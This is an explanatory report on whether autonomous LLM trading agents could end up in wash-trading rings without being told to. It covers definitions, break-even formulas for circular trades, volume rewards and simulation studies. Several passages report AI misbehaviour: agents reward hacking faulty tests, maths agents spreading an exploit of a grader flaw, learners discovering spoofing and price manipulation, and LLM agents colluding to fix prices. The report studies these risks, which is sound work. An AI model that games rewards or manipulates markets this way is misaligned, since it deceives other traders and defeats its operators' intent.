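# Could Autonomous Trading Agents Run Wash Trading Rings Without Being Told To?

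## Wash trades, and trading agents that hold wallets

A wash trade adds to an asset's recorded volume without any real change of ownership or market risk. In the simplest case, the same person is both buyer and seller. The United States has prohibited the practice in commodity markets since 1936, and most other countries ban it too. People still do it because a busy market looks popular and draws in buyers. Many crypto platforms create a more direct motive by offering volume rewards, meaning anything of value that traders get for trading more, such as tokens, rebates or a higher place in a ranking.

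Wash trades have usually happened because a person wanted them. A trading agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that decides on trades and carries them out itself. Its operator, the person or firm that deploys it, gives it a goal and some money and may never look at the individual trades. An agent could therefore make wash trades in pursuit of its goal even though nobody asked for them, and several agents might come to do so together. Whether this is realistic depends on what counts as a wash trade, what the agents can do, and how much the operator's instructions already implied.

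### What makes a trade a wash trade

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures markets in the United States. Its *Futures Glossary* defines wash trading as entering into transactions that look like purchases and sales "without incurring market risk or changing the trader's market position". The CFTC says the glossary does not state its legal views, so this definition is not a legal test.

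CME Group, which runs several large futures exchanges, has a stricter definition. Its *Wash Trades Prohibited* (2020), a notice on the exchanges' Rule 534, defines a wash trade as a wash result that the parties intended. A wash result is a purchase and a sale of the same instrument, at the same or a similar price, for accounts with the same or overlapping ownership. CME Group infers intent from prearrangement, or from orders that the parties knew, or reasonably should have known, would produce a wash result.

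The difference between these definitions matters for software. Anyone who has the trading records and knows who owns the accounts can check for a wash result, but the records don't show intent, and it is not obvious what intent would mean for a language model. So it is more useful to define a wash trade by its result alone and to treat intent as a separate question for exchanges and courts.

A self-trade is a trade in which one owner is both buyer and seller, whether on purpose or by accident. A ring is a group of accounts that trade mostly with one another and end with roughly the positions they started with. The accounts may belong to one owner or several.

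A wallet is a blockchain account controlled by a cryptographic key. The table shows 100 tokens, at $10 each, moving around two wallets and then around three, ignoring fees.

| Case | Trade | Wallet A | Wallet B | Wallet C | Volume so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wallets | Start | 100 tokens, $0 | 0 tokens, $1,000 | – | $0 |
| | A sells 100 to B | 0 tokens, $1,000 | 100 tokens, $0 | – | $1,000 |
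| | B sells 100 to A | 100 tokens, $0 | 0 tokens, $1,000 | – | $2,000 |
| Three wallets | Start | 100 tokens, $0 | 0 tokens, $1,000 | 0 tokens, $1,000 | $0 |
| | A sells 100 to B | 0 tokens, $1,000 | 100 tokens, $0 | 0 tokens, $1,000 | $1,000 |
| | B sells 100 to C | 0 tokens, $1,000 | 0 tokens, $1,000 | 100 tokens, $0 | $2,000 |
| | C sells 100 to A | 100 tokens, $0 | 0 tokens, $1,000 | 0 tokens, $1,000 | $3,000 |

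Every wallet ends with exactly what it had at the start, but the market shows $2,000 of volume with two wallets and $3,000 with three. With three wallets, no wallet sells back to the one it bought from, so the circle can be seen only by looking at all three together.

The three wallets don't need a common owner. CME Group's notice gives an example in which participants A, B and C must each reach a volume threshold to earn a rebate. They buy and sell similar quantities opposite one another at similar prices and end with their positions unchanged. CME Group treats this as a violation even if the three never arranged it, provided they know or have reason to know that the trades face no price competition or market risk. If the participants were three agents with different operators, the example would be close to the case that is hardest to rule out, in which agents trade in a circle to earn rebates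 without any agreement between them or their operators.

Some legitimate trading leaves traces similar to those of wash trading. A market maker offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference for the risk of holding inventory. It may trade enormous volumes and end the day with almost no position. Unlike a wash trader, though, it trades with other people, and the price can move against it between a purchase and a sale. An arbitrageur buys and sells equivalent assets in different markets at the same time to profit from a price gap, and also ends with no position. In crypto, arbitrage can look circular when a trader swaps token X for Y, Y for Z, and Z back into X, but the trader is moving between assets rather than passing one asset around a closed group of owners.

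Accidental self-trades are harder to separate from wash trades, and they matter more here. A firm may run one program that is buying and another that is selling, and an exchange may happen to match their orders. CME Group generally does not treat unintentional, incidental matches as violations. It also accepts matches between algorithms controlled by fully independent groups within a firm, as long as neither group knows about the other's orders. If one person or team controls both algorithms, however, matches on "more than an incidental basis" may count as wash trades. CME Group sets no numerical threshold and judges self-matches relative to the algorithm's own activity and the volume of the market. So if an operator's ten agents kept trading with each other on one CME market, the operator could not simply plead that the matches were accidental.

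The US tax rule on "wash sales" does not concern wash trading, although the CFTC lists the phrase as another name for it. Harness, a tax-services company, says section 1091 of the tax code denies a deduction for a loss on stock or securities if the investor buys substantially identical ones within 30 days before or after the sale. An investor who triggers this rule may well have traded with strangers at a real market price, and the volume is genuine. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation (2026), the rule has not covered crypto because its text refers to "stock or securities", while federal tax law generally treats digital assets as property. In June 2026 Congress was considering a bill to extend the rule to digital assets, and a text from the House Ways and Means Committee (2026) would replace "stock or securities" with "specified assets".

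### Order books, pools and wallets

Crypto trading takes place in two main kinds of market, and a circular trade looks different in each.

An order book is an exchange's list of open offers to buy and sell. The exchange's software matches each new order with an offer on the other side, and traders generally cannot see whose offer it is. Two accounts with the same owner can therefore trade with each other by chance. This is more likely in a thinly traded token, which may have few other traders.

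An automated market maker has no list of offers. It is a pool of two assets that quotes prices by formula and pays its fees to whoever supplied the assets. The best-known formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant:

x · y = k

where x is the number of tokens in the pool, y the number of dollars, and k a fixed number. Take a pool with 1,000 tokens and $10,000, so that k is 10 million and the price is $10. Someone who wants 10 tokens must leave the pool with 990, which requires 10,000,000 / 990 ≈ $10,101 on the other side. The buyer therefore pays about $101, and the price rises to about $10.20. This change in price, which the trader's own order has caused, is the price impact. If the buyer then sells the 10 tokens back before anyone else trades, the pool returns the $101 and the price goes back to $10. The round trip has added about $202 to recorded volume and cost only the fees,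 which at 0.3% a trade come to roughly 60 cents.

A trader in a pool always trades directly with the pool, so a circular trade there consists of a purchase and a matching sale, perhaps from two wallets with the same owner. This resembles what CME Group calls an indirect wash trade on its own exchanges, where someone buys from one party and sells to the same or another party at a similar price to avoid market risk.

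Pools also differ from conventional exchanges in who holds the assets. A conventional exchange or broker takes custody of its customers' assets and knows who the customers are. The Joint Committee on Taxation describes the alternative, decentralized finance, as trading through automatically executing software ("smart contracts") that never takes custody of the customer's private key. Whoever has the key can trade. One person or program can hold many keys, and a new wallet costs almost nothing to create. The blockchain publicly shows which wallets traded with each other, but not who controls them.

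### How a trading agent makes a trade

In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) survey research up to the end of September 2026 and describe a common loop. The agent takes in market information, draws on its memory of earlier experience, reasons about what to do, executes a trade, and learns from the outcome.

An operator might put $5,000 in a wallet and write "grow this account". Software around the model collects prices, news and the wallet's balance and passes them to the model, along with the goal and notes from earlier sessions. The model writes out some reasoning and ends with a tool call, a structured request to another program, for example to buy 50 tokens at no more than $10.05. That program checks the request against any limits the operator has set and signs the transaction with the wallet's key. The blockchain network then executes and records the transaction, which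 settles the trade and makes it very hard to undo. The software passes the new balance back to the model for the next round.

No step in this loop automatically gives the model the other trader's identity. The operator could supply a list of related wallets, or the agent could check the transfer history itself. Otherwise, the agent could trade with its operator's other wallets with nothing in its input to indicate it.

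It is harder to establish why a language-model agent made a trade than why a conventional trading algorithm did. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that a conventional algorithm's logic is written down, so a reviewer can inspect it, and that a validated version does the same thing each time it gets the same inputs. A language-model agent instead offers a free-text explanation, which can misstate why it acted. It may also decide differently on identical inputs, and it keeps memories that shape later orders. An agent's statement that it bought a token because the outlook was good is therefore weak evidence of its actual reason, and a suspicious sentence in its reasoning does not prove that the sentence drove the trade.

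Of the 185 studies that Xia and colleagues include, 80 test a complete system whose trades are evaluated in a backtest, a simulation or a live market. Only 47 of those 80 report explicit transaction costs. Fees are most of what a circular trade costs, so a test that leaves them out can make such trades look free.

Outside the laboratory, the use of trading agents is growing quickly from a small base. Robinhood, a US brokerage with roughly 29 million customers, began letting technically minded customers connect their own agents in May 2026. By late September, according to Robinhood (2026), more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, calls these transactions, but an agent may use a tool only to request a price, so the number of trades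 is probably much lower. The company has since announced agents within its own app that take instructions in plain English. Each agent can spend only the money in a separate account, and the customer approves every trade unless they turn that setting off.

Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase among the other firms that let customers connect agents, and Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*, reports agentic features at the crypto exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit. Alex Svanevik, the chief executive of the blockchain analytics company Nansen, told Ang that the turning point for ordinary investors had not yet come and would probably arrive in 2027. It is unclear how much of any market's volume comes from language-model agents. An agent at a broker works inside an account that the broker can freeze, so it is much more tightly controlled than an agent with its own keys.

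### Four degrees of instruction

"Without being told to" can mean several things. An operator's order may come close to asking for wash trades or have nothing to do with them, and it helps to fix a scale:

1. The operator orders wash trades. The agent gets two wallets and an instruction to trade between them.
2. The operator sets a volume target, such as $1 million of trades this week, and leaves the method open.
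3. The operator sets a profit or reward goal in a market that pays for volume. The order is "grow this account", and the exchange happens to offer rebates or an airdrop, which is a gift of free tokens to past users, often in proportion to their activity.
4. The operator sets a goal unrelated to volume, and circular trades arise by accident. One agent sells a token to reduce risk, another agent with the same operator buys it because it looks cheap, and the exchange matches them.

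The scale measures only what the agent was told, not what it was rewarded for or what it chose. At the third degree, for instance, the operator has asked for profit and the exchange pays for volume, but the agent may or may not choose circular trades to profit from those payments. To show that it chose one, an observer would want evidence that it had other options and information about who was on the other side. At the fourth degree, there may be no such choice, at least at first. An agent that notices the self-trades and continues is in a different position from one that never notices, even though their orders are identical.

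The same instruction can also fall at different degrees in different markets. Robinhood plans a feature that will let customers give an agent a standing instruction to look for opportunities overnight. That instruction belongs to the fourth degree in a market with no volume reward, but to the third if the agent has several wallets and trades on a crypto exchange that is giving tokens to its busiest users.

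Rings that nobody ordered belong to the third and fourth degrees. At the first degree, the agent is just a tool for a human scheme. The second is borderline because the operator never mentioned wash trades but did ask for trading volume, which wash trades produce, and must have had some idea of how an agent might supply it. Evidence from the second degree is still useful, because an agent that wash trades to meet a volume target has at least found the method without help, and could presumably find it again when the reward is a rebate.

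## Why and how an agent might end up trading with itself

An agent could wash trade without being told to, either because it finds that circular trades are profitable or because its own orders match by accident. A trader can calculate the cost of a circular trade almost exactly in advance, so working out whether it would be profitable is mostly arithmetic.

### When a round trip pays

Suppose an agent buys D dollars' worth of a token from an automated market maker and immediately sells it back. This adds about 2D to recorded volume. The pool charges a fee f on each trade, so the agent pays about 2fD, plus an amount g for gas, the blockchain network's charge for processing the two transactions. If the agent supplied a share s of the pool's assets, it gets that share of the fees back. A platform that pays a reward r per dollar of volume pays the agent 2rD. The agent therefore comes out ahead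 if

2rD > 2fD(1 − s) + g

or, dividing both sides by 2D,

r > f(1 − s) + g / (2D)

In a $1,000 round trip through a pool with a 0.3% fee, an agent that owns none of the pool pays $6 in fees and 2 cents in gas to create $2,000 of volume, so it breaks even at a reward of about 0.30% of volume. An agent that owns 90% of the pool gets $5.40 of the fees back, so it pays a net 62 cents and breaks even at about 0.03%. Gas hardly matters at this size, but it is a fixed cost, so on a $10 round trip it would come to 0.1% of volume.

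The formula leaves out price impact, which cancels out only if nobody else trades between the purchase and the sale. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes "sandwich attacks", in which someone sees a pending trade, buys just before it and sells just after it, at the trader's expense. A round trip that attracts such an attack costs more than the formula predicts.

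The formula also assumes that the pool's suppliers receive the whole fee, which is often not the case. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day tournament in which 3,505 agents traded 12 crypto tokens with their users' real money. Each trade cost 2.3%, of which the protocol took 2.0% and the pool's suppliers received only 0.3%. Someone who owned 90% of such a pool would still need a reward of more than 2.03% to profit.

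Some people do own almost all of a pool. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports findings by Kaiko, a crypto data company, that some token issuers set up short-lived pools on the trading protocol Uniswap, control the assets in them, and wash trade there to attract investors. They then sell their tokens to those investors for as much as 22 times their initial stake within about ten days. Their profit comes from later buyers, so the scheme doesn't depend on rewards from a platform.

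On an order book that charges no fee, trading with itself costs an agent almost nothing. The remaining risk is that an outsider takes one of the two orders. If an agent offers 100 tokens at $10 from one wallet and a stranger buys them before the agent can buy them with its other wallet, the agent has sold its tokens. Strangers are most likely to buy when the price is too low, so the agent will lose money on these sales on average, though not every time. Polymarket, an exchange where people bet on future events, came close to this case in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it had not charged transaction fees, and its users could control several wallets under pseudonyms.

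### Who pays for volume

The simplest volume reward is a direct payment. LooksRare and Rarible, two marketplaces for NFTs (unique tokens, often attached to digital art), gave out a fixed number of their own tokens each day. *A Game of NFTs* (2022) gives the formula for a user's reward:

R = (a / b) × c

where a is the user's volume that day, b the marketplace's total volume, and c the number of tokens on offer. The reward per dollar is therefore high when the market is quiet and falls as volume grows. Suppose a marketplace gives out $30,000 of tokens a day and has $1 million of genuine volume, so that the reward is 3% of volume. If wash trades cost 0.3% of volume, they stay profitable until total volume reaches $10 million, and by then 90% of it is fake.

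When one NFT sold on LooksRare for 91 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), the buyer and the seller each received about $3,500 in tokens, according to *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023). *A Game of NFTs* identifies 457 wash trading operations on LooksRare whose participants claimed their rewards. After marketplace fees and gas, 365 of them made a total profit of roughly $400 million, and the other 92 lost about $311,000 in total. An operation could lose money because the reward token's price dropped or because total volume was unusually high that day, so r is uncertain even when its formula is public.

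An airdrop is more uncertain still, because traders often don't know how the platform will divide the tokens, or whether there will be any. Many platforms award points in the meantime. AFX (2026), a crypto derivatives exchange, announced a points scheme ahead of its own token and said that traditional schemes "primarily reward raw trading volume". Even a rumour of a token can be enough to prompt wash trading. Polymarket's founder had hinted at one, and Sirolly, a doctoral student who studied wash trading on the exchange, told Fortune that peaks in wash trading were more likely to follow such rumours than news about the events people were betting on.

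Exchanges also pay market makers, through rebates or lower fees, to keep offers in the order book, a practice that is common outside crypto too. For example, the CFTC (2024) describes incentive programs at NFX, a new energy futures exchange, that were meant to promote liquidity and lower trading costs. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) lists rebates among the incentives at token exchanges, along with volume-based listing fees and rankings on price-comparison sites. The last two mainly benefit the exchange, which may have little reason to stop its customers' wash trades.

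Some schemes pay agents specifically. Olas, a crypto project that supports autonomous agents, gives its tokens to agents that are active on a blockchain, and pitches this to blockchains as a way to gain daily active users. It says the payments are for useful, verifiable work, and gives "making on-chain calls" as an example. Anyone can verify that an agent made a call, but it is much harder to verify that it was useful. The sponsor of each program sets the activity targets, and Flipside, a blockchain data company, mentions trading volume as a possible target. According to Olas, an agent that misses its targets for two consecutive periods loses its place. So an operator who enters an agent in a program with a volume target has given it a second-degree instruction, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

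### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people reward it as a target. Trading volume is a useful sign of a healthy market as long as traders have no reason to produce it for its own sake. When a platform pays for volume, traders look for the cheapest way to produce it, which is usually not the kind of trading the platform wanted to encourage.

The wash trading measured in *The Dark Side of NFTs* peaked on January 11, 2022, one day after the LooksRare marketplace launched. *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) estimates that wash trades made up 94.5% of LooksRare's volume over the period studied. The share stayed above 92% from January to April 2022, fell considerably after a large cut in the daily reward in May, and was 69.5% in January 2023. Other things changed during that year, including token prices,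 so the cut may not explain the whole decline. LooksRare also raised its fees, but *Non-fungible token transactions* (2022) suggests that many users kept exploiting the reward scheme. The break-even formula predicts this, because a smaller reward or a higher fee deters only those traders for whom the reward no longer covers the cost.

Volume rewards do not always lead to much wash trading, though. *A Game of NFTs* finds that wash trades account for about 85% of volume at LooksRare, but under 3% at Rarible, which had a similar scheme. Nearly all the wash trading operations that claimed rewards at Rarible were profitable, so people seem to have passed up profits there. Agents that compare opportunities continuously might pass up fewer.

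A similar problem has already appeared in commerce between agents. Virtuals, a platform where agents sell services to one another, pays the agents' builders according to the revenue their agents bring in. Forkast, a crypto news site, puts the program at $1 million a month and points out that it makes simulated commerce profitable. Some participants tried to manipulate the program's first round, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Virtual Protocol completes first epoch of Revenue Incentives for AI* (2026), and Virtuals responded by adding an integrity score.

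In *Add wash trading detection*, the user degenpepe7 divided each agent's number of different buyers by its number of transactions and concluded that about 90% of some 657 active agents looked suspicious or worse. This test is crude because an honest agent with a few loyal customers would also fail it. Agents with thousands of transactions and only one or two buyers are harder to explain innocently, but the count doesn't show whether the agents or their builders chose these transactions.

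### An agent that hits its own orders

An agent with an ordinary goal can end up making a circular trade in at least five ways. The first needs only one agent. Suppose it offers tokens for sale at $10.05 from one wallet. Later, it decides to buy from a second wallet, and the cheapest offer is $10.05. If its software lists only the second wallet's open orders, nothing marks the offer as its own, and it buys. This is an example of the fourth degree of instruction, because the operator's goal may have nothing to do with volume.

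Researchers have observed language models trading with themselves in this way, though from a single account and in a simulation. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, in 12-minute trading sessions on a simulated order book. In one task, the model had to act as a market maker without building up too large a position. Nobody mentioned wash trades to the model or rewarded it for trading volume.

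Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions and Haiku in 2 of 120. With a one-sentence reminder about conduct, Sonnet did so in 2 of 30 and Haiku in 1 of 120. Neither model traded with itself in a second task, where they only had to buy.

The software sent these models their own open orders every 60 seconds, but a complete list of orders is not enough if the model fails to check it. Sonnet also traded more than Haiku and quoted at several prices, which probably gave it more chances to cross its own orders. Nandi and colleagues had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so there is no record of whether Sonnet noticed what it was doing. A model that reasons before each order might trade with itself less often. The self-trades reliably stopped when a program checked each order and rejected any that would match the agent's own. For an agent with several wallets, such a check would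 have to cover all of them.

Self-trades also occur on real exchanges. Dubach checked 600 Polymarket markets for trades with the same wallet on both sides. These made up 1% of trading in the median market and 22% in the market with the highest share. Some may be accidental and others deliberate, and the wallets may belong to people or programs.

### Several agents with one operator

An operator may run several agents that do different jobs and have no information about each other's orders. The larger their share of the market's orders, the more often they will trade with each other. If they place 2% of the buy orders and 2% of the sell orders, and orders match at random, about 0.04% of volume will be self-trades. If they place half of each in a thin market, self-trades will be 25% of volume.

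Three such agents could end up trading in a circle. Agent A keeps its holdings below a limit, agent B buys after the price falls, and agent C buys when the price is rising. They trade 100 tokens at a time on an exchange that charges each side a fee of 0.1%. At the end of the week, the exchange pays each side a reward of 0.2% of its volume.

| Event | Reason | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Volume so far |
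|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100 tokens, $1,000.00 | 0 tokens, $2,000.00 | 0 tokens, $2,000.00 | $0 |
| A sells to B at $10.00 | A is over its limit; B thinks the price is low | 0 tokens, $1,999.00 | 100 tokens, $999.00 | 0 tokens, $2,000.00 | $1,000 |
| B sells to C at $10.20 | B takes its profit; C sees a rising price | 0 tokens, $1,999.00 | 0 tokens, $2,017.98 | 100 tokens, $978.98 | $2,020 |
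| C sells to A at $10.10 | The rise has stopped; A has room under its limit | 100 tokens, $987.99 | 0 tokens, $2,017.98 | 0 tokens, $1,987.97 | $3,030 |
| Exchange pays rewards | – | 100 tokens, $992.01 | 0 tokens, $2,022.02 | 0 tokens, $1,992.03 | $3,030 |

Each agent had a sensible reason for each trade, and each made an ordinary-looking profit or loss. But the operator owns the same 100 tokens as before. It has paid $6.06 in fees and received $12.12 in rewards, and the market's recorded volume is $3,030. This is still the fourth degree, since no agent was trying to create volume. But if the agents keep notes on what worked, they may record that busy weeks end with extra money. If one of them starts trading more for that reason, the volume is no longer entirely accidental.

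Ordinary trading programs have done something similar. The CFTC's 2021 settlement order *In the Matter of Coinbase Inc* describes two programs that Coinbase ran on its own crypto exchange between 2015 and 2018. The Hedger bought and sold to keep enough inventory for the company's brokerage customers. The Replicator copied other traders' orders from busy order books into quieter ones. The programs had "independent purposes", but they sometimes traded with each other.

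Coinbase included these trades in the volume it published, and data services such as CoinMarketCap had access to the figures. The company paid a $6.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The CFTC faulted Coinbase for recklessly reporting the two programs' trades, but did not find that anyone had meant the programs to trade with each other. The same order describes a Coinbase employee who deliberately traded Litecoin for Bitcoin between his own accounts. His wash trades made up as much as 99% of a day's volume in that pair. An outsider who saw only prices and volumes could not have told the accidental trades from the deliberate ones.

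An operator can prevent its own orders from matching each other by sending all its agents' orders through one program that tracks every account. An exchange can also block these matches, but only if it knows that the accounts have the same owner.

### Copies of one model with different operators

Many operators may build their agents on the same language model. In theory, one copy could sell to another in the morning and buy back in the afternoon, each following its own operator's instructions without knowing that the other existed. A group of such agents might look like a wash trading ring to an observer.

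The main objection is that copies of a model tend to make the same decision, and two agents that both want to buy cannot trade with each other. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a few hundred simulated agents that mimicked how three language models make decisions were enough to cause flash crashes, which happen when too many traders sell at once. In the tournament that Barton and colleagues describe, all the agents ran on a single model, and 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour.

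But the agents did not always move together. In the same tournament, 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute windows that contained both purchases and sales. Differences in the agents' settings, holdings and user instructions could explain much of this. Chance also plays a part. When Barton and colleagues showed newer models the same market situations three times and required them to trade, two versions of the Chinese model Qwen changed which asset they traded or whether they bought or sold in about 90–95% of situations, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did so in 35%.

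Some evidence suggests that language models also tend to trade against the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory experiment in which each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and sees others' trades. The models acted on their own hint in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. When the models ignored their hint because of others' trades, they tended to trade against the trend. Copies of the same model with different information could therefore often end up on opposite sides of the market.

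This is still far from a ring, which would require the same small group to trade with each other repeatedly and return to their starting positions. None of these studies observed that, so this route to a ring is supported only by reasoning. In the tournament, agents could not trade with each other directly, because they all traded with pools.

Even if this pattern occurred, most of the trades would not be wash trades, because the agents have different owners and each agent bears the risk that the price will move while it holds the tokens. Other traders would normally break up the pattern by offering better prices, so it could last only in a very thin market. Using a wider variety of models would help less than expected, since different models may disagree even more easily.

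### Volume as a stand-in for success

An agent may also come to treat volume as a sign that it is doing well. Suppose an operator writes "earn as much as you can from this exchange's airdrop". The airdrop is months away, but the exchange displays a points total every day, so the agent records the total in its notes and begins to treat an increase as progress. When it compares ways of earning points, it finds that an ordinary trade might lose 5%, while buying a token and selling it straight back costs a known fee. If the agent chooses the round trip, it has made a wash trade without planning to deceive other traders. It may not make money either, because it could greatly overestimate the airdrop's value.

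This is the third degree of instruction, or the second if the operator set a volume target. Unlike an accidental match, it involves a choice. Mao and colleagues cite evidence that trading agents can drift into behaviour resembling manipulation when their only stated goal is profit.

Coding experiments show that it can take little to start this kind of drift. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Of the 68 agents that worked in teams and had no earlier submissions to look at, 4 cheated. Of the 68 that worked alone and were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. That added statement described what the system rewarded without asking agents to cheat, much as an exchange's rules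 set out its payments for volume.

The comparison is limited because Vaid's agents could not pass by working honestly, whereas a trading agent can usually earn something by trading normally. Models also differ in whether they cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did in these experiments, even after seeing another agent succeed by cheating.

The surest remedy is for the platform to stop rewarding volume. An operator can also judge the agent by its account balance after fees and leave points out of the agent's notes, although that won't help if the reward for volume exceeds the cost of trading. In that case the agent needs a rule against circular trades, and preferably a check that enforces it.

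### Agents that reach an agreement

Finally, agents could agree to trade in a circle. Suppose the three participants in CME Group's example, who each need more volume to earn a rebate, are agents with different operators and a shared message channel. One suggests that they pass a token around at a fixed price until all three qualify, and the others accept. If their operators asked only for profit, this is again the third degree. Hansen and Lee distinguish herding, which is uncoordinated imitation, from collusion, which is deliberate coordination. These three agents are colluding, unlike copies of a model that happen to trade with each other.

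Such an agreement is riskier than trading between one owner's wallets. After each purchase, one agent holds tokens it didn't want and depends on the next agent to honour the agreement. Still, experiments have found that language-model agents can fix prices by exchanging messages, and Fortune reports on simulated markets in which trading bots colluded when left to themselves. A wash trading agreement would need similar cooperation, but price fixing is a different offence, and these results don't prove that agents would attempt wash trading.

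Agents might not need to negotiate if they can see what works for others. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A message from the cheater in favour of the cheat had no visible effect. With the message, 53 of 84 agents copied the cheat, and without it 54 of 84 did.

A group of Google DeepMind's mathematics agents behaved similarly. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, they had solved 37 of 71 problems when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. News of the flaw spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34. Only about 9% of the agents exploited the flaw readily, and another 5% joined in after hesitating, while 24% refused and raised the alarm.

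A public blockchain resembles such a shared library in one respect, since any agent can read which wallets traded and, often, which ones received rewards. A leaderboard makes the rewarded wallets even easier to find. An agent that noticed the best-paid wallets trading in circles might copy them without exchanging any messages. This too is untested so far, because the experiments concerned code and mathematics rather than trading.

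Cutting off private messages would therefore not be enough to prevent such rings. In Vaid's experiments with networks of 256 agents, 30% were cheating after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82% of agents cheating anyway, compared with 20% when the same cheat carried no label. This suggests that, on an exchange, it matters a great deal whether the first circular trades earn a reward.

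## Learning traders that discovered manipulation

Several researchers have tested whether a program rewarded only for profit will discover market manipulation, which means artificially moving prices for gain. Most of these programs do not use a language model. Some use reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and comes to favour the actions that earn the most. Others come from an evolutionary search, which tests many candidate strategies, keeps the best and randomly changes them.

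Either way, the program starts with no knowledge of markets or the law, so it cannot have picked up the idea of manipulation from a text. Its designers may still have made manipulation easy to find through their choice of rewards, available actions or simulated market, and those choices matter a great deal for wash trading.

### Why the trader's own price impact matters

An agent can learn to manipulate prices only if its trades affect prices while it is learning. A backtest replays recorded prices, so the agent's trades can't change them. If the agent buys 1,000 tokens at $10 and the recorded price an hour later is still $10, it gains nothing, however often it tries. In a simulated market, the same purchase might push the price to $10.50. Other traders might see the rise and buy too, taking the price to $11, and the agent could then sell to them at a profit.

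An early demonstration is *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020). The simulated market had one stock and 900 ordinary traders, who set their prices by a mix of the stock's fundamental value, its recent trend and chance. Another trader followed a fixed list of 800 moves, each to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. A genetic algorithm began with 10,000 random lists. In each generation it kept the 400 most profitable and produced the rest mainly by recombining those and changing moves at random. It ran for 1,500 generations, or 15 million runs of the simulated market.

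The winning list bought heavily near the start and drove up the price. Traders who followed the trend kept the price rising after its buying slowed, and the list then sold at the higher price. When Mizuta repeated the search with prices that did not react to the trader, as in a backtest, the winning list mostly just bought the stock while it was below its fundamental value.

Mizuta ran the experiment only once, and argues that one success is enough to show that the discovery is possible. That is reasonable, but a single experiment can't show how likely the discovery is. Every run within the experiment also used the same random numbers, so the winning list fitted one particular market and would be useless in another. This market was probably easier to manipulate than most, because Mizuta drew the weight that each trader gave to the trend from a range of 0 to 100, and the weight for fundamental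 value from a range of only 0 to 1.

To profit from moving the price, a manipulator needs either other traders who follow it, as in Mizuta's market, or uneven price impact. Without these, a round trip can move the price and still earn nothing, as in a constant-product pool. Impact is uneven under a square-root rule, for example, where buying four shares one at a time raises the price by four steps but selling all four at once lowers it by only two.

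Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, looked for manipulation that relies on uneven impact alone. In their simulated market, doubling an order increased its lasting effect on the price by only about 7%. The learner had 21 steps to trade and had to end with no shares. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last one, which made a small but statistically significant profit when prices were calm. When volatility was more than five times higher, a level based on real Microsoft share prices, the profit was no longer significant. Even a method given the exact market formula did no better at that volatility, because random price movements were much larger than the gain.

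This result is weaker than it looks because the reward formula counts money spent on purchases as income, which encourages buying, and the rules then force the learner to sell at the end. The learner could have arrived at the same pattern without learning anything about its price impact. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign in the formula, the learner sold first instead.

An agent needs to experience its own price impact only to learn manipulation that works through the price. Wash trading for a rebate can be profitable even if the price never moves, so an agent could learn it in a backtest that credited it with rebates. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) is a partial precedent, since it used reinforcement learning to generate some of its manipulative strategies. The manipulator did worse in the market itself but gained much more from its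 stake in the benchmark, similar to a wash trader who pays fees to earn a larger rebate.

### Learning to spoof

Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone accepts them, which gives a false impression of demand or supply. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested whether a profit-seeking program would discover it. The simulated exchange had 1,010 other traders, ten of which tried to predict price movements from the balance of buy and sell orders. Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand to check that spoofing was profitable, then replaced it with a learning program.

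The learner used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how much each action will eventually earn in each situation. It could buy immediately, offer to buy slightly below the market price, sell, cancel or renew its offers, or wait. It made between about $24,000 and $121,000 per simulated day, depending on the size of its orders, mainly at the expense of the ten traders who relied on the order book. A detector trained to recognise the handwritten spoofer gave the learner's behaviour an average score of 0.76 out of 1. A learner that could only buy immediately, sell or wait scored almost zero and made about $400 a day.

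Each action was legitimate on its own, so the learner did discover how to combine them. But it had every action spoofing requires, and Byrd already knew that spoofing was profitable in that market. For wash trading, the most important addition would be the ability to use a second account.

Byrd also used the detector during training, either to reduce the reward for profits that followed suspicious behaviour or to make suspicious actions less likely. The learner then scored below 0.08 and still made about $20,000 a day, roughly a third of what it had made by spoofing with the largest orders. Both methods work only for behaviour the detector recognises.

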